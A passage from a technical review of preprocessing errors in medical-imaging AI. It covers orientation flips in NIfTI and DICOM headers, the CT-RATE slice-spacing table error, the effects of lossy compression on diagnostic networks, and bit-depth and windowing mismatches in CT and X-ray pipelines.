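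Some headers give no orientation. The notebook *Orientation in MI and DICOM2NIfTI.ipynb* shows that a NIfTI file that uses neither qform nor sform records only voxel sizes, so any program that opens it has to assume an orientation. People also repair headers by copying them from another file. Neuroimaging Core's *Working with Clinical Data* suggests this to fix the wrong dimensions of CTs rebuilt from JPEG images. The guide warns that both files must have the same orientation and that the source must not be tilt-corrected. If the orientations differ, the copied header labels the wrong side as left.

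A mirrored brain scan looks normal because the brain's two halves are so similar, whereas an upside-down head is obvious. Radiologists usually view scans with the patient's left on the right of the screen, but some brain research software does the opposite, so a viewer may mistake a mirrored image for an ordinary display setting. In the chest and abdomen, anyone who looks at the image can spot the error from the position of the heart or liver.

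### Flips and mixed orientations in public datasets

Glen, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Beware (Surprisingly Common) Left-Right Flips in Your MRI Data*, found that left-right flips were widespread in open MRI repositories. The left and right sides of a person's functional scan were reversed relative to their anatomical scan because header information was wrong or missing.

The brain imaging software AFNI includes a check for flipped scans. It aligns the functional scan with the anatomical one twice, first as it is and then mirrored, and scores each alignment, with a lower score meaning a better fit. If the mirrored scan fits better, one of the two scans probably has a flip. *A Set of FMRI Quality Control Tools in AFNI* describes how the software also displays both results so that a researcher can confirm the finding by eye.

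The method cannot identify which scan is wrong, and it misses a flip that affects both. *Quality control practices in FMRI analysis* reports apparent flips in two subjects. To know which side was left, researchers would have needed outside evidence, such as a vitamin E capsule visible at a known place in the scan. The paper recommends excluding such subjects.

Flips along the length of the body also occur. In 2022, TCIA corrected the lesion coordinates in a low-dose CT collection because the z axis was reversed in almost all the Siemens data. In a scan of 300 slices numbered from 0, a lesion in slice 40 would have been labeled as slice 259, so a detector that found it in the right place would have been marked as missing it.

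Luu, Benedichuk and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets*, reviewed 54 datasets and read the headers of 14. They counted 6,592 images in RAS order, 5,012 in LPS and 3,473 in LAS, together about 90% of the total. These counts show how often a pipeline that ignores the header would get inconsistent arrays. They do not measure errors, since a correct header can describe any of the three orders.

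Even a dataset prepared for a competition can mix orientations. In BraTS-MET, a collection of brain metastases, Luu and colleagues found 1,359 patients in RAS order, 110 in LPS and 6 in LAS. A program that read only the arrays and assumed RAS order would load 110 heads facing backward and another 6 mirrored left to right. These make up only 8% of patients, so a developer who checked a handful of examples could miss them.

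Voxel spacing varied too. The review divided each image's largest spacing by its smallest and found a ratio of 1 for 7,968 images, between 1 and 2 for 7,152, and 2 or more for over 1,700. Spacing varied most in stroke and epilepsy surgery scans, some of which had slices more than 4 mm apart.

Datasets can still differ after identical preprocessing. Luu and colleagues put 125 scans of healthy people from one dataset and 54 from another through the same pipeline, then passed one slice per scan to a network trained on everyday photographs. Of the 1,024 features the network computed, 84% differed significantly between the datasets. These differences came from the scans and the people in them, so correcting a preprocessing mismatch would not remove them.

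### Effects of orientation errors on models

Luu and colleagues argue that inconsistent orientation makes models less reliable on new data, but they did not measure the effect. In the bone-age stress test described earlier, the fixed model's error rose when the team rotated or flipped the hand X-rays. These results come from two-dimensional images of one body part, so they don't show how much mirroring a brain scan would reduce a three-dimensional network's accuracy.

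The harm probably depends on the task. A network may outline a stroke equally well in a mirrored brain image, but the software would then report the stroke on the wrong side. The Dice score would not reveal this error if the reference outline had the same flip. Many developers mirror training images at random, which makes a network less sensitive to flips but does not correct the reported side.

Some researchers train networks to recover missing or unreliable orientation information. *Cardiac MRI Orientation Recognition and Standardization using Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the orientation recorded for a heart scan may not match the image, which can cause problems for segmentation. Its network sorts each slice into one of eight orientations (four rotations, each with and without a mirror flip), and software then undoes any rotation or flip.

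Kim, Haehn and Rampersad (2025), in *MRI Plane Orientation Detection using a Context-Aware 2.5D Model*, trained a network to recognise whether an MRI slice is axial, coronal or sagittal. They say that missing plane information can reduce the accuracy of diagnostic classifiers. Using neighbouring slices raised their network's accuracy from 98.74% to 99.49%. The network would still mislabel about 1 image in 200, so a pipeline that relied on it would introduce some orientation errors.

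### The CT-RATE spacing error

CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CTs with radiology reports, shows how a spacing error can arise and spread. ibrahimhamamci's dataset card, *CT-RATE*, lists 25,692 scans from 21,304 patients. The scans make up 50,188 volumes because the hospital often reconstructed a scan in more than one way.

In April 2024 farrell236 reported in *blank nifti header*, a discussion on the dataset's website, that the scans looked wrong in an ordinary viewer. The NIfTI headers lacked the spacing, origin, orientation and rescale values. One of the maintainers, sezginer, explained that the team had exported DICOM files from the hospital archive and saved the pixels as NumPy arrays because an existing model they used for comparison needed that format. The NumPy files could not hold the header information, which the team published in a separate table. The files also took up too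 much space, so the team converted them to NIfTI before publication. The only viewer they had used on the NIfTI files did not need the header information.

farrell236 copied the table's values into the headers, but some chests still looked squashed. The table itself was wrong. The team had calculated the slice spacing for each reconstruction but then listed the values by accession number, which identifies a whole examination. An examination with two reconstructions therefore had two values, such as 0.75 and 1.5 mm, and the anonymization code used the first for both. Some volumes with a true spacing of 1.5 mm were listed as 0.75 mm.

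A spacing of 0.75 mm is normal for a chest CT, so no program would reject it. farrell236 found the error by looking at the anatomy, and pointed out that nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system, relies on the recorded spacing. If nnU-Net resampled one of these volumes, the chest would be half its true height in the resulting array.

The maintainers corrected the table using records on a drive at the hospital. farrell236 confirmed that the known examples now looked right but had no automatic way to check the rest. A few other faults remained, including an upside-down volume and several head CTs among the chest CTs. sezginer expected the remaining flips to be too rare to affect models, though neither of them tested this.

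By then the error had reached another dataset, RadGenome-ChestCT, which contained CT-RATE scans resampled to a slice spacing of 3 mm using the first version of the table. In *Serious Issue Found in Your Dataset*, babbu3682 reported a scan that had grown from 408 slices to more than 800. Its true spacing was 1 mm, so resampling should have reduced it to 136 slices. If the table caused this, it must have listed a spacing of nearly 6 mm, which would make the scanned part of the patient about 2.4 metres long.

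The RadGenome team confirmed that they had used the faulty table and gave an example of the opposite error. For a scan listed with 0.75 mm slice spacing, their code had cut the number of slices to a quarter to reach 3 mm. The true spacing was 1.5 mm, so the new slices were 6 mm apart. A nodule 10 mm across would appear in one or two of them instead of three or four.

The repair of CT-RATE created a new risk. In *Create fix_metadata.py*, farrell236 contributed a script that writes the missing values into the headers. According to the dataset card, the maintainers have now applied the intensity and spacing corrections directly to the NIfTI files. *SliceWorld* (Tian and Song, 2026) accordingly describes the scans as already in HU. Code written for the original files applies the rescale values from the table itself, so on the corrected files it would apply the intercept a second time and give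 soft tissue the values of air. Spacing is safer, because writing the correct spacing into a header twice changes nothing.

Both versions are still in use. TorchIO, a Python library for medical images, loads the corrected files from a separate folder by default and offers the originals "with incorrect spatial metadata" as an option. Old code that reads the original folder still works as intended. The double conversion happens when someone runs that code on the corrected folder.

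A spacing error also affects any measurement made from a network's output, even if the outline is perfect. Software calculates a nodule's volume by multiplying the number of voxels inside the outline by the volume of one voxel. With voxels of 0.75 × 0.75 × 1.5 mm, a nodule of 500 mm³ contains about 593 voxels. If the header gives the slice spacing as 0.75 mm, the software reports 250 mm³. Doctors often judge a nodule by its growth between two scans. If the first scan has the correct spacing and the second has half the true value, a nodule that has doubled in volume appears not to have grown.

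## Lossy compression

A scan can lose detail before it reaches the network even if its shape, orientation and units are correct. Lossy compression shrinks a file by discarding the information that seems least important, whereas lossless compression restores every stored value exactly. After lossy compression, the decoded image has the same number of pixels as the original and nearly the same values, so a check on the array's shape or range will not detect the loss.

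A mismatch arises when developers train on original images and the hospital supplies compressed copies, or the reverse. Hospitals compress images to save archive space and to speed up telemedicine and cloud analysis, as Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate*. Some public datasets contain only compressed images, such as *BRSET*, a Brazilian collection of retinal photographs exported directly from the cameras as JPEG files. Most manufacturers of pathology slide scanners also use JPEG, according to *Learned Image Compression and Restoration for Digital Pathology* (2025). An image may be compressed several times, during storage, transmission and archiving, as *MSERNet* notes for ultrasound.

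### How JPEG discards detail

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Medical Image Compression*, describe the general scheme behind JPEG: transform the image, round the results, and pack them efficiently. For an 8-bit greyscale image, the encoder works as follows:

1. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat grey to a fine checkerboard. The strength of the pattern with frequencies u and v is F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]. The sum runs over all 64 pixels, and C is 1/√2 for frequency 0 and 1 otherwise.
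3. It divides each strength by a step size from a table and rounds to the nearest whole number. This is quantization, and it is where JPEG loses detail. Fine patterns generally have larger steps, so many of them become 0.
4. It packs the whole numbers losslessly. Long runs of zeros take up very little space.

The decoder multiplies each whole number by its step and reverses the transform, but it cannot recover what the rounding removed.

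JPEG compression can completely erase a small bright spot. At quality 50, the common libjpeg software uses a table whose smallest step is 10. A block might have the value 128 everywhere except for one pixel at 148, which could be a tiny calcification. The transform spreads the extra 20 grey levels over 64 patterns, each with a strength below 5. Every strength is less than half its step and rounds to 0, so the decoded block is a uniform 128. At quality 90, the steps are about a fifth as large, and a blurred trace of the spot survives.

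JPEG compression rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks may no longer join smoothly. Strong compression leaves a visible grid with lines every 8 pixels.

### JPEG 2000

JPEG 2000 replaces the cosine transform with wavelets. It splits the image into a half-size version and the detail needed to restore the full size, then repeats the split several times, each time on the smaller version. The simplest kind of wavelet turns neighbouring pixel values of 100 and 108 into their average, 104, and each value's difference from it, 4. If the encoder drops the difference, both pixels decode as 104.

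JPEG 2000 uses longer, overlapping filters, so it does not normally produce a grid of blocks. Instead, it blurs fine texture and can leave ripples beside sharp edges. *Review of Image Quality Assessment Methods for Compressed Images* calls these ripples ringing artefacts. JPEG 2000 images may therefore contain artefacts that were absent from a network's JPEG training images, even if the files are equally small.

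JPEG 2000 also has a lossless mode, so the format alone does not show whether an image has lost detail.

### Compression ratios and DICOM's record of past compression

The compression ratio is the original file size divided by the compressed size, so a 30 MB image that shrinks to 3 MB has a ratio of 10:1. The same ratio can leave very different amounts of information. At 10:1, an image with 8 bits per pixel keeps 0.8 bits per pixel, one with 16 bits keeps 1.6, and a 24-bit colour image keeps 2.4. Content also matters, because the black background of a mammogram compresses to almost nothing and leaves more of the file for the breast. JPEG's quality setting fixes the quantization step sizes rather than the ratio, so the file size depends on the image.

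Many studies also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which equals 10 × log₁₀(r² / mean squared error), where r is the range of possible values. PSNR is no easier to compare across studies, because they use different values of r. *The Effect of Lossy Compression on 3D Medical Images Segmentation* (Kurmukov, Zavolovich and colleagues, 2024) uses 4,096 for CT, while *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification* (Jo, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses 65,535 for mammograms. The larger range adds 24 decibels to the PSNR for the same mean squared error.

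The DICOM standard has header fields for an image's compression history. The Lossy Image Compression field is "01" if the image has ever undergone lossy compression and "00" if it has not, and software must not change "01" back to "00". Two other fields, Lossy Image Compression Ratio and Lossy Image Compression Method, can hold an entry for each round of compression.

The Transfer Syntax UID gives only the file's current encoding. If an archive decompresses a lossy JPEG image before sending it, this field identifies the image as uncompressed, although decompression does not restore the lost detail. A pipeline that checks only the transfer syntax would treat the image as an original. Ordinary PNG and NIfTI files do not keep the DICOM compression fields, so a converted dataset usually has no record of past compression unless somebody keeps one separately.

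### Mammograms, chest X-rays and CT

Jo and colleagues trained a small network on mammograms from 9,111 women to separate cancers from normal and benign cases. Using JPEG 2000, they compressed only the test images in one experiment and both the training and test images in another. The AUC on the original images was 0.87.

| JPEG 2000 ratio | AUC when trained on originals (test-time change) | AUC when trained at the same ratio (matched comparison) |
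|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 1,000:1 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 5,000:1 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 10,000:1 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

At 10,000:1, the loss was 0.14 under the mismatch, compared with the 0.06 that a matched comparison alone would have shown. The pipeline shrank every image to 30% of its original size after compression, so the network never received the finest detail even from the originals. This makes its tolerance of 1,000:1 less surprising. The team did not report results for small calcifications separately.

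Kohzai and colleagues tested a commercial product, EIRL X-ray Lung Nodule, on chest X-rays from 335 patients who later had surgery. The hospital's archive software compressed the images with a wavelet method. The product found the nodule in 188 patients (56.1%) on uncompressed images, 184 (54.9%) at 10:1 and 175 (52.2%) at 50:1. Only the results at 50:1 were significantly worse. False positives fell from 13% to 10%, which suggests that compression removed some of the features that trigger both true and false detections. The researchers used the default threshold throughout, so the study does not show whether a lower one would have recovered the lost detections.

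If faint lesions suffered first, the losses should have been concentrated among ground-glass nodules, which are hazy and have low contrast. The counts are too small to settle this:

| Type of nodule | Patients | Detected, uncompressed | Detected at 10:1 | Detected at 50:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-glass | 46 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Part-solid | 42 | 27 | 26 | 24 |
| Solid | 247 | 153 | 151 | 144 |

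At 50:1 compression, the product lost one of its eight ground-glass detections and nine of its 153 solid ones. It had few ground-glass detections to lose because it already missed most ground-glass nodules without compression. The median diameter of the nodules it detected stayed at 22 mm, so the study gives no clear sign that small nodules were lost first.

Fracture detection may be more sensitive to compression than nodule detection because a fracture line can be very thin. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, a network that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, stayed about 90% accurate when JPEG compression reduced file size by up to 70%. For a 90% reduction (10:1), the study reports only that accuracy stayed above 81%.

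Kurmukov and colleagues trained nnU-Net to outline 15 organs on uncompressed abdominal CT scans from a collection of 300, then tested it on JPEG 2000 copies. The average Dice score was 0.971 at 2:1 compression, 0.969 at 20:1 and 0.946 at 50:1. A second network, Swin UNETR, scored much lower but followed the same pattern, with 0.614 up to 20:1 and 0.603 at 50:1. Most of an organ lies far from its edge, so blurring the edge changes the Dice score only slightly, and these results therefore don't show that a detector of small lesions would tolerate 20:1.

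### Retinal photographs and pathology slides

Retinal photographs gave a worse result. In Singapore's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, clinics send photographs to a central team of graders. Yip, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems*, trained a network on 76,370 of these photographs, which were already JPEG files averaging 350 KB. They then tested it on 71,896 others, first as they were and then after further JPEG compression:

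| Average file size | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 KB (as in training) | 0.936 | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| 300 KB | 0.921 | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| 250 KB | 0.900 | 83.5% | 88.8% |
| 200 KB | 0.896 | 85.6% | 85.3% |
| 150 KB | 0.891 | 90.5% | 72.4% |

The fall in AUC was statistically significant at 250 KB and below. Going from 350 to 150 KB is a further reduction of only 2.3:1, though the total ratio from the camera's raw data would be much higher. The harm was greater than the fall in AUC suggests. At 150 KB, the network would wrongly refer 276 of every 1,000 eyes without referable disease, compared with 81 at the original size. Measuring sensitivity alone would not have revealed the problem, because sensitivity fell and then returned to exactly its starting value.

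A heat map of one healthy eye showed that this happened because the network responded to pixelated patches as if they were signs of disease. Yip and colleagues suggest that compression can also make real haemorrhages harder to distinguish from the background, which would account for the lower sensitivity at 250 KB. Shrinking the images may have protected the mammogram network, but it did not protect this one, whose pipeline scaled every photograph to 512 × 512 pixels before analysis.

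On pathology slides, the effect of compression depends heavily on the choice of network. Ji, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, trained four networks to outline lung cancer on lossless tiles from 86 slides, then tested them on JPEG 2000 copies. SegFormer, a transformer, fell from an average Dice score of 0.821 to 0.800 at 10:1, 0.767 at 15:1 and 0.546 at 80:1. A U-Net built on the small MobileNetV3 began at 0.824 and still reached 0.749 at 80:1. The researchers attribute the difference to architecture and found convolutional networks more robust than the transformer. Their figures only partly support this, since a U-Net built on ResNet-50, also convolutional, fell from 0.768 to 0.546.

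In capsule endoscopy, too, networks trained on the same images can differ in how well they tolerate compression. *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026) tested two networks on images from a swallowable camera. The AUC of the network that received only the colour image fell from 0.751 to 0.718 at JPEG quality 25. The other network also received a map of where blood was likely to be, and its AUC stayed at 0.80. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new version of a model will tolerate the same compression as the old one.

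### Why some studies find harm and others do not

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the size of the features each task depends on. Organs are large and smooth, so the CT networks could lose fine detail with little effect. Early diabetic eye disease appears as small dots, which resemble compression artefacts. *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* makes a similar comparison in pathology. An older classifier that relied on the size and position of gland openings tolerated a 99.6% reduction in file size, while deep learning models tolerated somewhat less than 97%. The study attributes this to large structures surviving heavy compression even when tissue texture does not.

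Training on compressed images also helps. In Jo and colleagues' study, a network trained on images compressed at 5,000:1 had an AUC of 0.78 on images compressed at 10,000:1, compared with 0.73 for the network trained on originals. Its AUC on the originals was still 0.87. Kurmukov and colleagues likewise found no loss in performance when networks trained on CT scans compressed by up to 20:1 were given less compressed scans. For classification and segmentation, then, a model trained on moderately compressed images may be safer than one trained only on originals.

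This does not hold for networks that reconstruct MRI images from incomplete measurements, because they have to produce fine detail themselves. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) showed that testing these networks on public MRI databases can give misleading results. Many of the databases hold images that have already been processed in ways their users do not know about, sometimes including JPEG compression. The team compressed knee scans, then trained and tested reconstruction methods at each quality level. At JPEG quality 75, a neural network's measured error was 30% lower than without compression, although the reconstructions looked alike. The error fell without any improvement in the network, because the reference images had lost the same detail as the reconstructions. The paper also reports that methods trained on processed data produced poorer images from unprocessed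 measurements, which are what a real scanner provides.

### Compression as a shortcut

As with the pixel encodings in the RSNA haemorrhage data, a network could learn to recognise compression instead of a disease if the two often occur together. This could happen if a cancer centre receives most of its cancer cases from other hospitals over a link that compresses images, while its healthy cases come from its own lossless archive.

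Suppose that 80% of the cancer images and 10% of the healthy images in a dataset have JPEG block edges. A network that detects only the block edges has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. For a yes-or-no score, the AUC is the average of the two, or 0.85. A test set from the same source would give the same AUC. The AUC would drop to 0.5 at a hospital that compresses every image, where the network would classify every patient as having cancer, and at a hospital that compresses none, where it would classify every patient as healthy.

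If one hospital compresses its images and also treats sicker patients, a model can use the compression artefacts to recognise the hospital and so help predict the diagnosis. Comparing the DICOM compression fields between sick and healthy patients, and between sites, can reveal this pattern before training if the fields are complete.

*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) documents this kind of imbalance outside medicine, in a benchmark for programs that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images. The real and generated images had different file formats, and one detector implausibly appeared to improve under strong JPEG compression. After the researchers gave all images the same light compression, the overall AUC on lightly compressed images changed by no more than 0.01, but the apparent effect of stronger compression changed. The detectors needed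 no training, so they had not learned the format difference as a shortcut. The imbalance had instead distorted the robustness test, and it could do the same in a medical study.

### Limits for human readers

Radiology societies recommend maximum compression ratios based mainly on what radiologists can see and diagnose. For mammography, Jo and colleagues report limits of 15:1 in the United Kingdom, 20:1 in Germany and 25:1 in Canada. Their network tolerated far higher ratios. On chest X-rays, Kohzai and colleagues found that the product they tested had limits similar to those in earlier studies of human readers, who coped with 10:1 but did worse at 50:1.

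Kurmukov and colleagues showed two radiologists pairs of images with different compression and asked which looked better. The radiologists could not tell uncompressed images from those compressed by up to 5:1, but they began to notice a difference at 10:1, a ratio at which the segmentation networks were still unaffected. This does not show that the networks were more robust than the radiologists, because a radiologist who notices a difference may still make the correct diagnosis.

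In pathology, compression that doesn't impair human diagnosis may still impair a model. Ji and colleagues cite studies in which pathologists' diagnoses remained reliable at compression ratios of 20:1 for stomach biopsies and 32:1 for breast biopsies. At 20:1, the Dice score of their own SegFormer network had fallen from 0.821 to 0.739. The results aren't directly comparable, because the network outlined tumours rather than diagnosing them and the tissues differed. Still, a laboratory that compressed its slides to 20:1 based on the human studies could degrade such a network's performance without any pathologist noticing a problem.

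## Bit depth and windowing

Lossy compression mainly removes fine spatial detail. Preprocessing can also remove fine differences in brightness, either by clipping the intensity range with a window or by saving the image at a lower bit depth. Bit depth is the number of bits for each pixel value. 8 bits allow 256 values, 12 bits allow 4,096 and 16 bits allow 65,536.

### The window formula

A window has a level L, which is its centre, and a width W. Software clips each intensity x to the range from L − W/2 to L + W/2 and then scales the result to the output range. For an output from 0 to 1, the formula is:

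y = (min(max(x, L − W/2), L + W/2) − (L − W/2)) / W

For 8-bit output, software multiplies y by 255 and rounds. *Uncovering Latent Pathological Signatures in Pulmonary CT via Cross-Window Knowledge Distillation* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the windowing formula with five windows to the same chest CTs. The lung window has a level of −600 and a width of 1500, so it covers −1350 to 150 HU. It maps lung tissue at −850 HU to 0.33 and soft tissue at 40 HU to 0.93. The mediastinal window, with a level of 20 and a width of 350, maps the same lung tissue to 0 (black) and the soft tissue to 0.56.

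The DICOM standard's linear window differs slightly from this formula because it shifts the centre by half a unit and divides by W − 1. With a brain window of level 40 and width 80, blood at 65 HU becomes 0.82 instead of 0.81. A difference this small is unlikely to change a diagnosis, but pipelines that use different versions will not produce identical arrays.

### Rounding before or after windowing

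If software maps 4,096 HU values to 256 grey levels, each level covers 16 HU, so a brain window 80 HU wide applied afterwards contains only about five levels. Applying the window first spreads all 256 levels over 80 HU, in steps of about 0.3 HU. These steps are finer than the whole-number HU values in most CT files, so the rounding loses almost nothing.

Suppose a stroke lowers the density of a patch of brain from 38 to 33 HU. If the pipeline applies the window before rounding, the healthy tissue becomes 0.47 and the damaged tissue 0.41. If it rounds first, both values fall in the same 16 HU step and become 0.40, so the stroke disappears. Fresh blood at 65 HU still stands out at 0.80, so someone who checked the pipeline on a large haemorrhage might not notice the error.

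This fault can arise when a research pipeline windows the original HU values but the hospital's software supplies an 8-bit export of the full range. A later program cannot recover the lost levels or any values that an earlier window clipped. For example, a scan saved with the lung window above shows everything over 150 HU as the same white, so applying a bone window later cannot restore the detail inside a rib.

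Applying a window twice is worse. If an array has already been windowed to the range 0 to 1 and a program treats those values as HU, the lung window maps 0 to 0.900 and 1 to 0.901, so the network receives an almost uniform light grey image.

### One window name, several settings

Haemorrhage detectors often use three windows at once and put one in each colour channel of a network built for photographs. According to *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings* (2018), this lets the network combine clues, because a fracture in the bone window can point to bleeding beside it in the brain window. *An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Integrated into the Clinical Workflow* uses the same three window names with other numbers, and *HU to RGB transformation with automatic windows selection for intracranial hemorrhage classification* lists a third set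 as common. The table gives level / width in HU:

| Paper | Brain | Subdural | Bone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings* | 40 / 80 | 175 / 50 | 500 / 3000 |
| *An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Integrated into the Clinical Workflow* | 30 / 80 | 80 / 200 | 600 / 2800 |
| *HU to RGB transformation with automatic windows selection for intracranial hemorrhage classification* | 40 / 80 | 100 / 200 | 600 / 2800 |

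A brain window with a width of 80 HU and a level of 30 HU ends at 70 HU, so blood denser than that appears as white as the skull. Raising the level to 40 HU moves the upper limit to 80 HU, which separates most blood from bone.

The subdural setting of 175 / 50 looks like a misprint. As printed, it keeps only 150 to 200 HU, which excludes both brain tissue and fresh blood. With the two numbers swapped, it keeps about −38 to 138 HU, a sensible range for finding blood next to the skull. If the original code used that range, anyone who rebuilt the pipeline from the paper would give the network one channel in which the whole brain is black.

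nnU-Net, the segmentation system mentioned earlier, sets its window automatically by calculating a clipping range from the intensities in the training set. For CT angiograms of stroke patients, *Clinically-Informed Preprocessing Improves Stroke Segmentation in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports an automatic range of about −3 to 342 HU, while the researchers chose a window of 0 to 90 HU. Tissue at 45 HU lies halfway up the researchers' window but only 14% of the way up the automatic one. The hospital needs to use the range stored with the model, because recalculating it from local scans would give a different window.

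### Windows and lookup tables in X-ray headers

X-ray pixel values have no scale like HU, so no standard chest or hand window suits every machine. Instead, the DICOM header may contain suggested display settings, such as a window centre and width or a lookup table that lists an output value for each input value. A table can follow a curve, which brightens some tones more than others.

*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) describes how Google used these fields to prepare training images for medical versions of its Gemini models. The pipeline applied the lookup table, or the first one if there were several, and the window if the header defined one. It then stretched the result to the full range of a 16-bit PNG file. X-rays that arrived already converted to image files were left unchanged, so the training data mixed images converted by Google with images converted elsewhere.

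When a DICOM header contains both a display table and a display window, the standard treats them as alternatives, so a hospital program that applies only one could produce a different array from a research pipeline that applies both.

The suggested window records a display preference, so it can vary for reasons unrelated to the patient. A manufacturer may calculate it from the image or use a preset for each body part. A hospital may configure its machines for the contrast its radiologists like, and a radiographer may adjust an image before sending it to the archive. Two hospitals can therefore store similar chest images with very different windows, and software that later edits the window in the header changes the network's input without changing the stored pixel values.

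Many pipelines ignore the header and scale each image from its minimum to its maximum. Take an X-ray with stored values from 0 to 4095 and a suggested window of level 2000 and width 2000:

| Stored value | With the header's window | With minimum–maximum scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1500 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2500 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 3500 | 1 | 0.85 |

The difference between the two middle values is 0.50 with the header's window and 0.24 without it. Without the window, a network trained on windowed images would receive about half the expected contrast in this range, as well as detail in the darkest and brightest areas that its training images lacked.

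As with padding values on CT, a few extreme pixels can change the scaling of the whole image. If the maximum of 4095 came from a metal marker and the brightest tissue was 3200, a pixel value of 2500 would scale to 0.61 with the marker and 0.78 without it.

### Saving and loading 16-bit files

Developers often save prepared X-rays as ordinary image files, many of which hold only 8 bits per channel. PNG, TIFF and JPEG 2000 can hold 16, but Philips Labs' *Mammography*, a tutorial for developers, warns that choosing one of these formats does not guarantee a 16-bit image. Some Python libraries cannot save or open 16-bit images, and most others do so only if the programmer explicitly requests it.

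The `imread` function in OpenCV, a widely used image library, converts a 16-bit PNG to 8 bits without warning unless the programmer passes a flag such as `IMREAD_UNCHANGED`. If the training code passed the flag and the hospital's code did not, they would read different pixel values from the same file.

Keeping only the upper 8 bits of a 16-bit file leaves 256 grey levels if software stretched the image's values to run from 0 to 65,535. It leaves only 16 if the file holds a 12-bit X-ray with its original values of 0 to 4095. Later scaling to between 0 and 1 restores the overall brightness, so the 16-level image looks roughly right apart from visible bands in smooth areas.

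Philips Labs advises developers to count the grey levels in a saved image, because its minimum and maximum don't show how many it contains. An 8-bit image multiplied by 257 runs from 0 to 65,535 but still contains at most 256 different values.

The mammography study described earlier, *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection*, used the public mammogram collection CBIS-DDSM. The paper gives no figures for the loss with 8-bit PNGs or the recovery with 16-bit ones, so it supports keeping 16 bits but can't be used to estimate the benefit.

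The same study trained two simpler classifiers, the better of which reached an AUC of 0.90. Both relied heavily on an image's average brightness, the spread of its brightness, and its height and width. Changing the window directly alters both brightness measures, so such models may be especially vulnerable to a windowing mismatch, although the study did not test this.

### WindowNet and the value of full bit depth

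Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of bit depth on chest X-ray classification in *WindowNet*. They used MIMIC, a collection of 377,110 images with 12-bit values, because other large public collections did not offer full bit depth. The publishers of ChestX-ray14, for example, had reduced its images to 8 bits. A developer who trains on such a collection starts with a different bit depth from the one hospitals use.

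The team trained networks to recognise 14 labels, including pneumonia and fracture, and reported the average AUC:

| Network and input | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard network, 8-bit | 0.759 |
| Standard network, 12-bit | 0.772 |
| Standard network, 12-bit with the best fixed window | 0.775 |
| WindowNet's architecture without clipping | 0.790 |
| The same, trained with random brightness and contrast | 0.804 |
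| WindowNet with learned windows | 0.812 |

The team tested each network on the same kind of input it was trained on. The comparison shows that developers gain slightly from using full bit depth, but it doesn't test what happens when a network trained on 12-bit images receives 8-bit ones.

Windowing accounts for only part of the gain in average AUC from 0.759 to 0.812. Going from 8 to 12 bits added 0.013, WindowNet's extra layers without clipping added 0.018, and the learned windows added the remaining 0.022. The changes varied between findings. With the standard network, the AUC for pneumonia rose from 0.659 to 0.698 at full bit depth, while the AUC for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, hardly changed. For fractures, WindowNet scored lower than the standard 8-bit network (0.615 against 0.664).

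WindowNet adds a layer that multiplies each pixel by 255/W, subtracts 255/W × (L − W/2), and clips the result to between 0 and 255. This is the window formula with an 8-bit range. Because L and W only set the multiplier and offset, training can adjust them along with the rest of the network. *Practical Window Setting Optimization for Medical Image Deep Learning* (2018) had already used learned windows on CT to detect haemorrhages and urinary stones.

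A learned window moves part of the preprocessing into the model, so nobody has to reimplement that part for deployment and risk getting it wrong. But the model then depends on the units of its input. One of WindowNet's starting windows has a level of 2500 and a width of 3000, so it keeps stored values from 1000 to 4000. If a hospital supplied 8-bit images, every value would be 255 or less, and this window would turn the whole image black.

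The standard 12-bit network should be less sensitive to such a change. Its pipeline scales the 12-bit values to 0–255 before they reach the network, so an 8-bit copy that covers the same range differs only by rounding. The danger is greater if the 8-bit conversion also applied a window.

### Changing the CT window of a trained model

Most studies of CT windows are also matched comparisons. Østmo, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2025), in *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT*, trained a separate network to outline liver tumours with each of four windows:

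| Window | Level / width (HU) | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the full range | 0 / 2000 | 0.552 |
| Abdomen | 150 / 500 | 0.628 |
| Liver | 91 / 196 | 0.629 |
| Tumour | 65 / 169 | 0.634 |

Networks trained with different reasonable soft-tissue windows gave nearly the same results. A trained network still needs the window used in its training, because a tumour at 65 HU becomes 0.50 with the tumour window but 0.33 with the abdomen window.

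Lung models show a similar pattern. Peng and colleagues trained separate models to detect chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with different windows. Before they used one of these models to help train the others, the others had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.81 on 100 test patients. With so few patients, the ranking of the windows is uncertain.

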